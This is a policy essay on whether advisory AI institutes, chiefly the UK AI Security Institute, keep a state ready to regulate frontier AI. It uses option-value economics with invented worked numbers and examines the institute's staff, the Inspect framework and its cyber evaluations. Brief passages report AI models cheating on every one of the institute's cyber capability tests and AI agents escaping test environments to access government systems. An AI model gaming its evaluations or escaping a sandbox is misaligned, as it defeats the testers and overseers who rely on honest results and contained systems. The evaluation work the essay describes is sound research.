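# Do advisory AI institutes preserve a state's option to regulate?

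## Advisory AI institutes, regulators and the claim that one prepares for the other

An advisory AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and reports its findings to ministers, but cannot give companies orders. The United Kingdom opened the first in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore set up bodies on the same model, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). The OECD lists the UK institute under advisory bodies in its catalogue of AI policies.

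One reason for a government to set up an advisory AI institute without passing binding rules is that the institute keeps the option of regulation open. It gathers staff, test methods and working relationships with AI developers, which a regulator can take over if the state later decides to regulate. Australia and the UK offer evidence on whether this works. Australia created an institute while dropping its planned mandatory guardrails in late 2025, and proposed a regulator a year later. In the UK, plans to legislate for the institute have repeatedly stalled.

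### What an institute does and what a regulator can do

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) sets out three functions for the new UK body: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety, and helping governments, companies, academics and the public exchange information voluntarily. The institute focuses on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

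*Our First Year* (2024), by Ilott and Leung, the institute's director and chief technology officer at the time, describes several forms of testing. In automated tests, a model answers hundreds of questions, which gives a quick measure of its abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model by hand. In "human uplift" studies, which resemble drug trials, ordinary users such as novices or computer science students work with the model, and researchers measure whether it helps them complete a potentially harmful task. The institute tested 16 models in its first year. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement to parliament by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI.

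The institute uses its test results to give advice. Its founding department wrote that the institute "is not a regulator", that it would not label any system safe, and that it would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. Ilott and Leung describe the purpose of the tests as giving governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when and how to intervene", but another body has to carry out any intervention.

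A regulator can compel developers to act because it holds statutory powers, which come from an act of parliament. Suppose that testers find that an unreleased model can talk a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. An advisory institute can tell the developer and warn ministers, and the developer may well listen. A regulator with full powers could have demanded the model even if the company did not want to share it. It could also set a binding rule on safeguards, investigate what the company knew, halt the release, and fine the company if it went ahead anyway.

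The UK has few of these powers over frontier AI. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require incident reports, and restrict or halt deployment. The committee praised the institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ.

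*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) recounts that in autumn 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them, and that access resumed after 17 days. The British government had no power to issue an order, so it negotiated. In the same weeks, Narayan made a request to developers, quoted in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026): "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

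### Statutory footing and statutory powers

Debates about these bodies often confuse statutory footing with statutory powers. A body has a statutory footing when an act of parliament establishes it and sets out its duties, and it has statutory powers when an act lets it compel others. A body can have either without the other.

The UK institute has neither a statutory footing nor powers. It is a research organisation inside a government department, and ministers were able to rename it in 2025 without passing a law. The National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of health data, holds a statutory post independent of the health department but has no powers beyond issuing guidance. The Information Commissioner's Office has both a statutory footing and powers over data protection. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) drew this contrast and recommended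 the Guardian as a model for the AI institute.

The remaining combination, powers without a legal footing for the expert body, is easy to create because an act can give the powers to ministers. In October 2026 the government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that comes close to this. According to Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the clause would let the government inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require developers to run tests and apply sanctions if they refused. It would apply to developers through essential services, so a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. A minister with such powers could send in the institute's testers even if the institute still did not exist in law.

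The confusion matters because people who agree that the institute should be "in law" want different kinds of body. Ilott and Leung welcomed the plan for a statutory footing as a step towards "the power and independence" their work required. A statutory footing can make the institute independent, but whether it also gives it power depends on the rest of the act. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the footing but opposed regulatory powers, arguing that developers and others trust the institute as a technical body and would trust it less as a regulator. The campaign group ControlAI proposes turning it into an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether the government would add binding functions to the institute's advisory role. The minister replied that existing regulators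 should oversee most AI systems at the point of use.

### The option argument in five premises

A state can regulate AI without an advisory institute, because Parliament can pass an AI act whenever it has the votes. But it may lack the ability to regulate well and at short notice, so the argument that an institute preserves the option to regulate has to be about readiness. The five premises below are a reconstruction of that argument, assembled from separate statements by officials and scholars.

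1. The institute builds what a regulator needs. It acquires people who understand frontier models, tests that detect dangerous abilities and contacts inside the companies, and it has them sooner than a regulator starting from nothing. The premise would suffer if a new regulator turned out to need mostly other things, such as investigators, or lawyers who can defend a decision in court. It would suffer too if the tests proved too weak to carry a legal decision. The founding department itself warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's capabilities or show that its safeguards work.

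2. These assets last. Against this would count a steady loss of specialists to companies that pay more, tests that newer models outgrow, and developers who withdraw the access they once gave. An institute can replace what it loses, so the thing to look for is a net decline, or a cost of replacement close to the cost of starting afresh.

3. A regulator can take them over. This passing of staff, methods and relationships is what the report calls inheritance. Specialists who resign rather than transfer would be evidence against it, as would a regulator in another department that writes its own tests. Relationships are the hardest case. If developers are candid with the institute because it cannot punish them, as the Tony Blair Institute's worry about trust implies, then a regulator may inherit the address book and lose the candour.

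4. The state will use them when the need appears. To use them is to exercise the option, that is, to pass and apply binding rules after a period of waiting. A government that had a capable institute, acknowledged a serious danger and still passed nothing for years would count heavily against this premise, and more heavily if ministers cited the institute as a reason why no law was necessary. A defender can always reply that the need has not appeared yet. The premise is therefore only testable if someone says beforehand what the need would look like.

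5. Waiting does not cost too much in the meantime. The evidence against it would be harm that a binding rule would probably have prevented, or a step that no later rule can undo. The Commons committee singles out models with open weights, whose internal parameters anyone can download, as difficult to control after release. It also reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. Incidents of that kind bear on the premise only as far as a rule in force at the time would have stopped them, which is hard to establish for any single case.

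If the staff leave or the tests become outdated, the state is still legally free to regulate but is no readier to do so than it was before. If the staff stay and the tests remain current, but no government ever uses them to regulate, the institute may still have been worth its budget as a laboratory, though not as preparation for a regulator. Waiting can also do too much harm even when the preparation goes perfectly. The economics of option value covers how to weigh that harm against the benefit of deciding later with better information.

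The policy in dispute is an advisory institute without binding rules, and the serious alternative is an institute with some. Comparing the policy with doing nothing is too easy a test, because an institute would almost certainly leave a state better prepared to regulate than inaction would.

### Who makes the argument

The clearest version of the claim is in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it, that a technology with such military importance will inevitably require some government oversight, and that building the capacity for that oversight takes years. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating now and prepare to regulate competently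 later.

They argue for holding back because of the record of early rules. The personal computer made the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an attempt to regulate home taping, mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Rules are also hard to change once they exist. But they argue that governments shouldn't simply wait, because recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing legal authorities all take years. They want governments to hire more top specialists than present rules require, and to spend almost without limit to do it.

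This is good support for starting early, but weaker support for the later steps of the argument. Winter and Bullock write at length about recruiting experts and very little about how staff or methods would move from one public body to another. They largely assume, rather than show, that the state will act when it must. They also report that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. They do mention a device that would help, the "if-then" rule, which legislators pass in advance and which takes effect only when a specified condition occurs. Such a rule would define what counts as a need to act before anyone had a motive to deny it.

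LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) calls for legal measures as well as government capability. Its programme includes mandatory reporting to government, public transparency duties, whistleblower protection and, later, audits. It also calls for the American counterpart of the UK institute to be written into statute. LawAI's summary of the essay lists "legal authorities" beside institutions and information channels as things to build quickly. A government that funds an institute but passes no legislation has adopted about half of this strategy and cannot cite the essay to justify omitting the rest.

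The Tony Blair Institute's paper similarly proposed a narrow first act to build "regulatory capacity", with the AI institute's tools and information available to other regulators. It allowed that a new regulator for frontier AI might eventually be necessary. But it too called for binding duties at once, requiring risk management and reporting from the best-resourced developers.

British governments have come closer to arguing that capability alone is enough, without quite saying so. The department that founded the institute wrote in 2023 that better understanding of AI had to come first and would then inform regulation, and that the institute's research might produce ways to check whether companies comply. It did not promise that the institute's people would ever staff a regulator. In an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief, Narayan, then a junior minister, told the Commons about three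 things the government was doing to ensure responsible AI. He listed the institute first, as "deep capability in Government", followed by a wider private AI testing industry and regulation at the point of use. An MP then asked him whether voluntary commitments were enough.

### The factory inspectors of 1833

Narayan supported the preference for capability with a historical example in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October 2026, which the government published as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said that during the Industrial Revolution parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people "means more than simply passing new laws" and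 requires institutions with the expertise to act.

This is a sound argument against law without capability, and it lends some support to the first premise. A state that already has its experts when it legislates may avoid years in which its rules go unenforced. But in this example the laws came first, so the inspectors had something to enforce from the day they started, whereas the option argument puts the experts before the law. The example doesn't show what four inspectors would have achieved in mills that no law covered, or whether their presence would have brought a law any closer.

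In late 2026, the UK has the opposite problem from the one Narayan described. It employs more than a hundred specialists but has no frontier AI statute for them to enforce. Narayan said in the same speech, "We will legislate wherever necessary", so he was not claiming that expertise could replace law. The option argument depends on that statement being true, and the history of the inspectorate cannot show that it is.

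## What option value is and when waiting to regulate is worth its cost

Option value is the worth of being able to decide later, with better information, instead of committing now. The idea in this form comes from two papers on land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied whether to develop or preserve a natural area when the value of either choice is uncertain. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who wait can still build the road if they learn it is worth more than the forest, but once they build it, they cannot bring the forest back if they learn that people valued it more. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent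 to risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model in two periods. In the first period the planner either develops the land for good or leaves it alone. At the start of the second, the planner learns what each use will bring, and can still choose either one if the land is undeveloped. Write D for the second-period benefit of development and P for the benefit of preservation. A planner who will see D and P before choosing can expect the average of whichever turns out larger, E[max(D, P)]. A planner who has to choose on averages alone gets only the larger of the two averages, max(E[D], E[P]). Option value is the difference:

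option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

It is never negative, because a planner who sees the outcome first can always make the choice they would have made blind.

Economists reached the same result by studying investment, most fully in a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives a simple example. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will produce one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. It loses a year of sales but avoids the risk of paying $800 for a factory that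 would be worth only $550 if the price fell. The flexibility is worth the difference, $86. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

Fisher proved that the two models are formally the same. Being able to postpone a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting, and that information helps only while the decision is still open. An AI institute therefore creates no option value, however good its research, if the state will not act on what it learns.

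### The conditions for waiting to have value

Lecture slides by the economist Jinhua Zhao list four conditions under which waiting has value. The payoff must be uncertain, the decision-maker must learn by delaying, delay must be possible, and the commitment must be irreversible or costly to reverse.

AI regulation easily meets the first condition, and an advisory institute exists largely to meet the second. Regulation also meets the irreversibility condition because, as Winter and Bullock point out, rules are hard to change. The remaining condition is the ability to act later. Pindyck's example assumes that the widget firm has this ability and will build if the price reaches $150.

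In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses the theory to argue against passing AI bills. He says regulators hold a "real option", economists' term for an option over an investment or policy rather than shares. They can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they see what needs regulating. He adds that American agencies can already use consumer protection and product recall powers in the meantime. He applies the first three conditions fairly, but says little about whether a legislature that waited would then pass the law it turned out to need.

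Not every postponed decision is an option. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, takes three requirements for an option from the management scholars Adner and Levinthal: a credible right to act, a bounded loss while waiting, and a meaningful decision at the end. A parliament certainly has the right to act. The other two are harder to meet, since nobody can promise that the losses from an unregulated technology will stay small, and a government can let the time for a decision pass without holding a vote.

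The same study distinguishes waiting, which keeps a firm flexible but builds no capability of its own, from running a pilot, which means spending money now to be in a better position later. An advisory institute is closer to a pilot, which makes the policy more defensible than mere delay. But in the study's model, a pilot's only benefit is that it improves a later decision.

### Irreversibility on both sides

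Henry's planners faced one irreversible act, cutting down the forest, but a government deciding about AI faces two, because a law can be hard to repeal and the harm from not having one can be hard to reverse. The original theory so favours neither side in advance. Arrow and Fisher used it to support conservation, since leaving the land alone kept both choices open. Rinehart uses it to support leaving companies alone, because he treats the law as the step that is hard to undo. Someone who thought releasing a dangerous model was harder to undo could use the same mathematics to argue for holding the model back.

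Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models both kinds of irreversibility together. Society cannot recover the costs of a pollution policy, which is a reason to wait, but it also cannot repair the damage pollution does, which is a reason to act. In his example, a policy costing $2 billion would prevent an expected $2.5 billion of damage, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting it. But the government will learn in ten years whether the damage per ton is high or low, and waiting for that information is better by $87 million. If the pollutant decays half as fast, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting the policy now is better by $162 million. Adopting it now is also better, by $98 million, if the pollutant decays at the original rate but the government could recover 90% of the policy's cost on reversing it.

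The second change is more useful for AI policy, because legislators can choose how reversible a law is. ICLE, an American law-and-economics centre, appeals to the "option value of information" in arguing for regulatory restraint. It also recommends that future AI rules include periodic reviews and sunset clauses, under which a rule lapses unless legislators renew it. These measures weaken the case for waiting, which rests partly on the fear of being stuck with a bad law, because they make a law easier to abandon. Still, policy can be very hard to reverse. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the best timing of environmental policy more than irreversible damage does.

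The best-known account of the opposite danger in technology is David Collingridge's "dilemma of control", from his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him as writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He also argued that by the time people discover the bad consequences, the technology is often so much a part of the economy that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

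A government that waits therefore gets better information but finds it harder to act on. Part of the difficulty is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that as a technology spreads, more groups gain an interest in its survival and resist controls. The article also gives reasons to think the dilemma doesn't always hold. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they started to clean them up, but they did succeed. Regulators understood what came out of an exhaust pipe even when the engine was new, and they won the argument for controls as traffic grew. This worked only because the environment could withstand the delay.

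The article finds that a technology is hardest to control when it causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond, and when the technology is a diffuse, loosely defined set of capabilities. General-purpose AI fits all three descriptions, so the history of car exhausts offers limited reassurance about AI. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, and he favoured governance that adapts as evidence arrives.

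Whether waiting is worth its cost depends a good deal on how fast the state learns and how fast the technology changes. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that, in climate policy, waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while early action is worth more when learning is slow and tipping points may arrive quickly. An AI institute can speed up learning but has much less influence over how fast the technology changes.

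### A worked example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A government faces a new technology over two periods. The technology carries a serious risk with probability 0.3 and is otherwise benign. The government finds out which at the end of the first period. Regulation costs society 15 in each period and prevents all harm. Without regulation, a serious risk does harm worth 20 in the first period and 100 in the second. The table gives the cost of four policies.

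| Policy | Cost if the risk is serious | Cost if it is benign | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent law now | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Law now, repealed if the risk proves benign | 30 | 15 | 19.5 |
| Never regulate | 120 | 0 | 36 |
| Wait, then surely regulate if the risk is serious | 35 | 0 | 10.5 |

Waiting is clearly better here. Its advantage comes entirely from the benign case, in which the government avoids an unnecessary law. In the serious case, waiting is slightly worse than legislating from the start, because society suffers the first-period harm of 20 and saves only 15.

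Fisher's formula shows how much of this is due to learning. Suppose the government waits but learns nothing. In the second period, regulating would have a certain cost of 15 and not regulating an expected harm of 30, so the government would regulate. Its total expected cost would be 21, with 6 from the first period and 15 from the second. Learning lowers that total to 10.5. The option value is the size of the reduction, which is coincidentally also 10.5.

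The last row of the table contains the word "surely", and most of the result depends on it. Let q be the probability that the government does regulate in the second period if the risk proves serious. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.3 × [20 + 15q + 100(1 − q)] = 36 − 25.5q

At q = 1 this gives the 10.5 in the table. At q = 0 it gives 36, the cost of never regulating, because a government that waits and then does nothing has in effect chosen never to regulate. Waiting beats the permanent law when q is above about 0.24, but it beats the repealable law only when q is above about 0.65.

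Waiting is therefore easy to defend against a law that nobody could ever repeal, and much harder to defend against one that could readily be repealed. Real laws fall somewhere between. If the government would repeal an unnecessary law with probability one half, the law costs 24.75 and waiting is the better choice when q is above about 0.44. Anyone who doubts that parliament would repeal a bad law should have similar doubts about whether it would pass a necessary one, because both require parliamentary time and a government willing to take on whoever benefits from the present arrangement.

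The thresholds also rise with the size of the second-period harm. If that harm is 500 instead of 100, q has to exceed about 0.87 for waiting to beat even the permanent law, and about 0.94 for it to beat the repealable one. Once the first-period harm passes 50, the repealable law is better than waiting even if later action is certain (q = 1).

In the example, Collingridge's dilemma appears as a higher cost of regulating late. Suppose companies and their customers have built so much around the unregulated technology that a second-period law costs 45 instead of 15. Waiting and then acting with certainty would then cost 19.5, the same as the repealable law, so waiting would lose its whole advantage. The same interests that raise the cost would probably also lower q.

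### Readiness and willingness

Two different things can stop a government from regulating in time. It may lack the people, methods and information to do so, or it may have them and decide not to. It helps to write q as a product:

q = readiness × willingness

Readiness is the probability that the state can regulate competently when the need appears. Willingness is the probability that a state with this ability passes binding rules and applies them. *Social Control of Technological Risks* supports this division, describing the capacity to control a risk as a mixture of technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support. Technical competence and administrative capacity belong to readiness, and political support belongs to willingness. Legal authority affects both. For example, an enabling power lets ministers make binding rules later without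 a new act. That leaves less work to do and gives parliament one less chance to refuse, though a minister still has to use the power.

An advisory institute works mainly on readiness. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state without one has a readiness of 0.4 and a willingness of 0.8. Then q is 0.32 and waiting costs about 27.8, which is better than a permanent law but much worse than a repealable one. Even a perfectly willing government could not raise q to 0.65 with a readiness of 0.4. This is the best argument for the institute, because without such a body the state has no good case for waiting.

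If the institute raises readiness to 0.9 and willingness stays at 0.8, q rises to 0.72, the cost of waiting falls to about 17.6, and waiting costs less than either kind of law. The institute would then reduce expected costs by about 10 and be worth any budget below that.

But willingness may fall from 0.8 if ministers or companies cite the institute as a reason not to legislate. If it falls below about 0.36, q drops below its original 0.32, and the state is less likely to regulate in time than if it had never founded the institute. Willingness would have to fall by more than half, so this objection is hard to prove.

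A smaller fall in willingness is enough to make waiting worse than passing a repealable law. With readiness at 0.9, waiting is better only if willingness stays above about 0.72. Between 0.36 and 0.72, waiting with an institute is better than waiting without one, but passing the law is better than either.

An institute might also make a government more willing to regulate, as well as more prepared to. Winter and Bullock consider the objection that governments with more capacity to regulate will do so too readily, because officials who have a hammer start to "hallucinate nails". They accept the concern as legitimate and answer it with oversight by elected politicians. Bullock (2026), in a shorter version of the argument, suggests that companies might even welcome this capacity, since it could allow a government to respond in a targeted way if public demand for regulation surges. Evidence on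 how governments with institutes have behaved is needed to tell whether institutes make governments more or less willing to regulate overall.

### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that a law passed today works perfectly, which is too generous. If a state without experts is poorly equipped to regulate later, it is also poorly equipped to regulate now. If an early law prevented only 40% of the first-period harm, and the regulator then learned on the job and prevented all harm after that, the repealable law would cost 23.1 instead of 19.5, and waiting would be better when q exceeded about 0.51. This strengthens the case for waiting, but not enough to justify it when the government is unlikely to act.

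The government in the example also never regulates by mistake after waiting. If it sometimes imposed a law on a benign technology, whether because of bad tests or the eagerness that Winter and Bullock discuss, waiting would lose some of its advantage. The example also leaves out any harm to companies from the delay. Rinehart concedes that what he calls an option for the regulator is uncertainty about future rules for a business, and that this is one reason some large companies ask for legislation.

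The example's largest simplification is that the government learns the truth at the end of the first period whatever it does, when in reality what it learns depends on its policy. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, studies the case where regulators discover harms only as people use AI. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because society then finds the problems sooner and can react to them. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, which describes his work for general readers, lists misinformation and disruption to education as harms that are hard to assess in a laboratory. If the government in the example could learn only from use, and its law kept the technology out of use, it would learn nothing. It would then keep the law in the second period to be safe and pay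 the full 30.

Gans's result is weaker for harms that society could not easily reverse after discovering them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also model a society that learns about the risks over time, and they conclude that adoption should be gradual. Waiting until a novice has made a pathogen with a model's help would be a dangerous way to learn that the model could provide such help.

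Some knowledge comes only through regulation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI system can be released immediately or must undergo a restricted trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. The regulator gets this information because it can require the trial. An advisory institute can run such trials too, but only on the models that developers choose to share.

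If the government in the example could learn the truth only under a law, the ranking would reverse, and waiting would be worse even if the government were certain to act. A government that waited would know no more in the second period and would regulate to be safe, at a total cost of 21. The repealable law, which lets the government learn and then drop the rules if they prove unnecessary, would still cost 19.5.

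A light reporting duty could supply much of the same information. Winter and Bullock describe an American rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, that would have required developers of the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and security measures to the government. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. If such a duty cost 1 in the example and gave the government the information it needed, waiting with the duty in force would cost 11.5, provided the government was certain to act afterwards. Waiting would cost less than the repealable law when q exceeded about 0.69.

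## Staff and test methods a future regulator could take over

In the worked example, an institute raised the state's readiness to regulate from 0.4 to 0.9. Whether a real institute does something similar depends on how much of what it builds a regulator could use, and on how long it lasts. The UK institute is the natural one to examine because it is the oldest and, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), has the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body.

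### People, money and pay

The AI Security Institute's technical team had just over 30 researchers in May 2024, according to the institute's blog at the time, and now has more than 100 members. The institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since it began, according to the July 2026 annual report of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026). By its own description, the institute has a budget of £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion.

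The institute's funding looks secure for now. The chancellor pledged it £240 million in the 2025 spending review, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Reports of another £120 million emerged ahead of the October 2026 Budget, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) confirms the figure, describing it as additional investment for testing, research and the development of technical standards. The £120 million is nearly two years' funding at the present rate, but how much it raises the annual budget depends on how many years it has to cover.

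Pay is more awkward, because AI companies offer more than the civil service can. The AI Security Institute's advertised salaries for technical staff combine a base salary with a "technical talent allowance", which the institute describes as ordinary pay under a civil service name. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. According to one of the institute's job advertisements, at least one research post sat outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because it needed deep expertise in frontier AI. Even the top job is modestly paid by the industry's standards. The institute's June 2026 advertisement, *Director AISI*, offered between £100,000 and £162,500.

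The institute also needed a way to hire quickly. Leading AI researchers expect to go from application to first day in about a week, but civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. The law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, exempt some appointments from open competition, though it usually does so only in rare cases. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it tried "Class Approvals", which let the institute recruit a small number of people without competition as long as the roles and interviews met agreed conditions. The commission monitored the results, expanded the scheme and then offered it to other public bodies.

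This is good evidence for the first premise. The institute argued in its business case that the skills it needed could not be found elsewhere in government, and hiring people with those skills required negotiating with another public body. A regulator set up in a hurry could now follow that precedent, but it would not automatically get the same terms. The commission gave the allowance for exceptions to the department, and such exceptions provide specialist skills for a fixed period. A regulator outside the civil service, like the communications regulator Ofcom, would have to set its own rules on hiring and pay.

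The published totals do not show how many specialists have left. Growth from 30 to 100 means that many more have arrived than left, as the second premise requires, but this could have happened with either a stable core or rapid turnover of people on short contracts.

Turnover among the institute's leaders is easier to see. Ilott was director in November 2024. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had replaced him. By November 2026 the institute had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September 2026 and took on a second role advising the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

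The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, also left in 2026. In *Reflections on AISI* he cites family reasons, says he is moving back to California to start a nonprofit research organisation, and describes the staff who remain as "a deep bench of excellent, driven talent". He was recruiting his own replacement, so he had a reason to praise the team. Still, the institute has changed its director twice in two years and kept growing, so it does not seem to depend on any one person.

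### Inspect

The institute's most portable asset is Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models that it released as open source in spring 2024. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model approaches them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. A solver can simply put a question to the model and record the answer, or it can let the model use software tools over many steps. The scorer can compare an answer with a known solution or ask a second model to grade it.

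Because the parts are separate, a tester can run last year's tasks on this year's model, or keep the model and tasks and change only the tools. The institute has since published dozens of ready-made evaluations, a toolkit for running AI agents in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts of what a model did. In June 2026 it released parts of the engineering system behind its own tests.

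Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, and Ilott and Leung say that some leading AI developers do too. Some companies and contractors would therefore already know a new regulator's main tool.

Inspect, the tool the UK institute created, is free, so even a regulator in a country that never had an institute could download it. Creating Inspect counts as a way the UK institute helped preserve the option to regulate, but continued access to it is not a reason to maintain an institute. Only a state's own institute can give it staff who know when a result is misleading, and the tests and findings too sensitive to publish.

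### One evaluation from question to finding

In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute evaluated the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 model. The institute's blog summaries of this and its other cyber tests show how it does this work.

The testers in this case first ask how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out on its own and how it compares with earlier models. They then need tasks that stand in for an attack. Some are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Others take place on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attacker must complete a long series of steps, each depending on the last. The institute had recently built two ranges and tested seven models on them.

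Next the testers decide how much computing power the model may use on each attempt, which can change the result. The institute and the company Irregular found that models succeed more often on cyber tasks when they can use more computing power. The institute later found that raising the usual limits changes how difficult a task models can solve and how fast AI appears to be improving.

The model then attempts the tasks in a sandbox while the software records every action. Someone has to examine the transcripts before anyone relies on the score, because a model can reach the right answer in a way the testers did not intend. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

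The institute reported that GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. This is useful to a minister and to OpenAI. The institute uses such findings in its daily dealings with companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. But no British law set a standard for the model to meet, and the tests were not designed to apply one, so the finding does not settle whether OpenAI should have been allowed to release the model.

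### What testing does not teach

A regulator would first need a legal threshold to turn such findings into decisions that bind a company. If a law barred the release of any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, the regulator would have to specify which tasks count, how often the model must succeed and how much computing power the tester may use. Since a model can fail with little computing power and succeed with more, a company and a regulator could both test it honestly and disagree about whether its release was legal.

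The institute has some experience of helping to set limits for AI models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 28 international partners agreed that frontier models should not have certain abilities, such as offensive chemical or biological capabilities, without safeguards. Ilott and Leung wrote later that year that the institute was working with industry, academics and other governments on specific thresholds. Irving recalls that, within days of his arrival, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments. This work is close to what a regulator does when it drafts a standard, although nobody could be fined for falling short.

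How close the institute can get also depends on the risk. Irving distinguishes dangers that developers already defend against from those whose details are in dispute. Companies accept that people may try to misuse models to make biological weapons, and they have built safeguards that the institute can try to break. A rule could require safeguards to withstand such tests. For a long time, developers had deployed no defence against people losing control of an AI system, so researchers had to simulate one to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed some monitoring. Irving considers alignment, the problem of making a system reliably behave as intended, harder still to test. In November 2026 the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's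 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A regulator that took over all the institute's testers might still not know what to require of companies in these areas.

Rulemaking is a separate skill, because a regulator has to consult the companies it will regulate, estimate what a rule will cost them, answer objections and write duties precise enough to enforce. Even experienced staff need time to do this. Ofcom had regulated broadcasters and telephone companies for two decades when the UK's Online Safety Act became law in October 2023, but its first codes on illegal content didn't come into force until March 2025. The institute has begun to write about good technical practice for frontier developers, which would help with the content of a rule but not with the procedure for making one.

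A company facing a penalty can normally see and dispute the evidence against it, but the institute keeps some of its results secret because they could help an attacker. A court might find ways to protect those results, but someone would have to design the tests and records for use in a hearing. The company's lawyers could also challenge the results by citing the institute's candid publications on cheating, computing budgets and unreliable automated grading. However, the statistical methods the institute has developed to measure some of these uncertainties would help in a dispute over evidence, as would open-source tests, which a company could rerun for itself.

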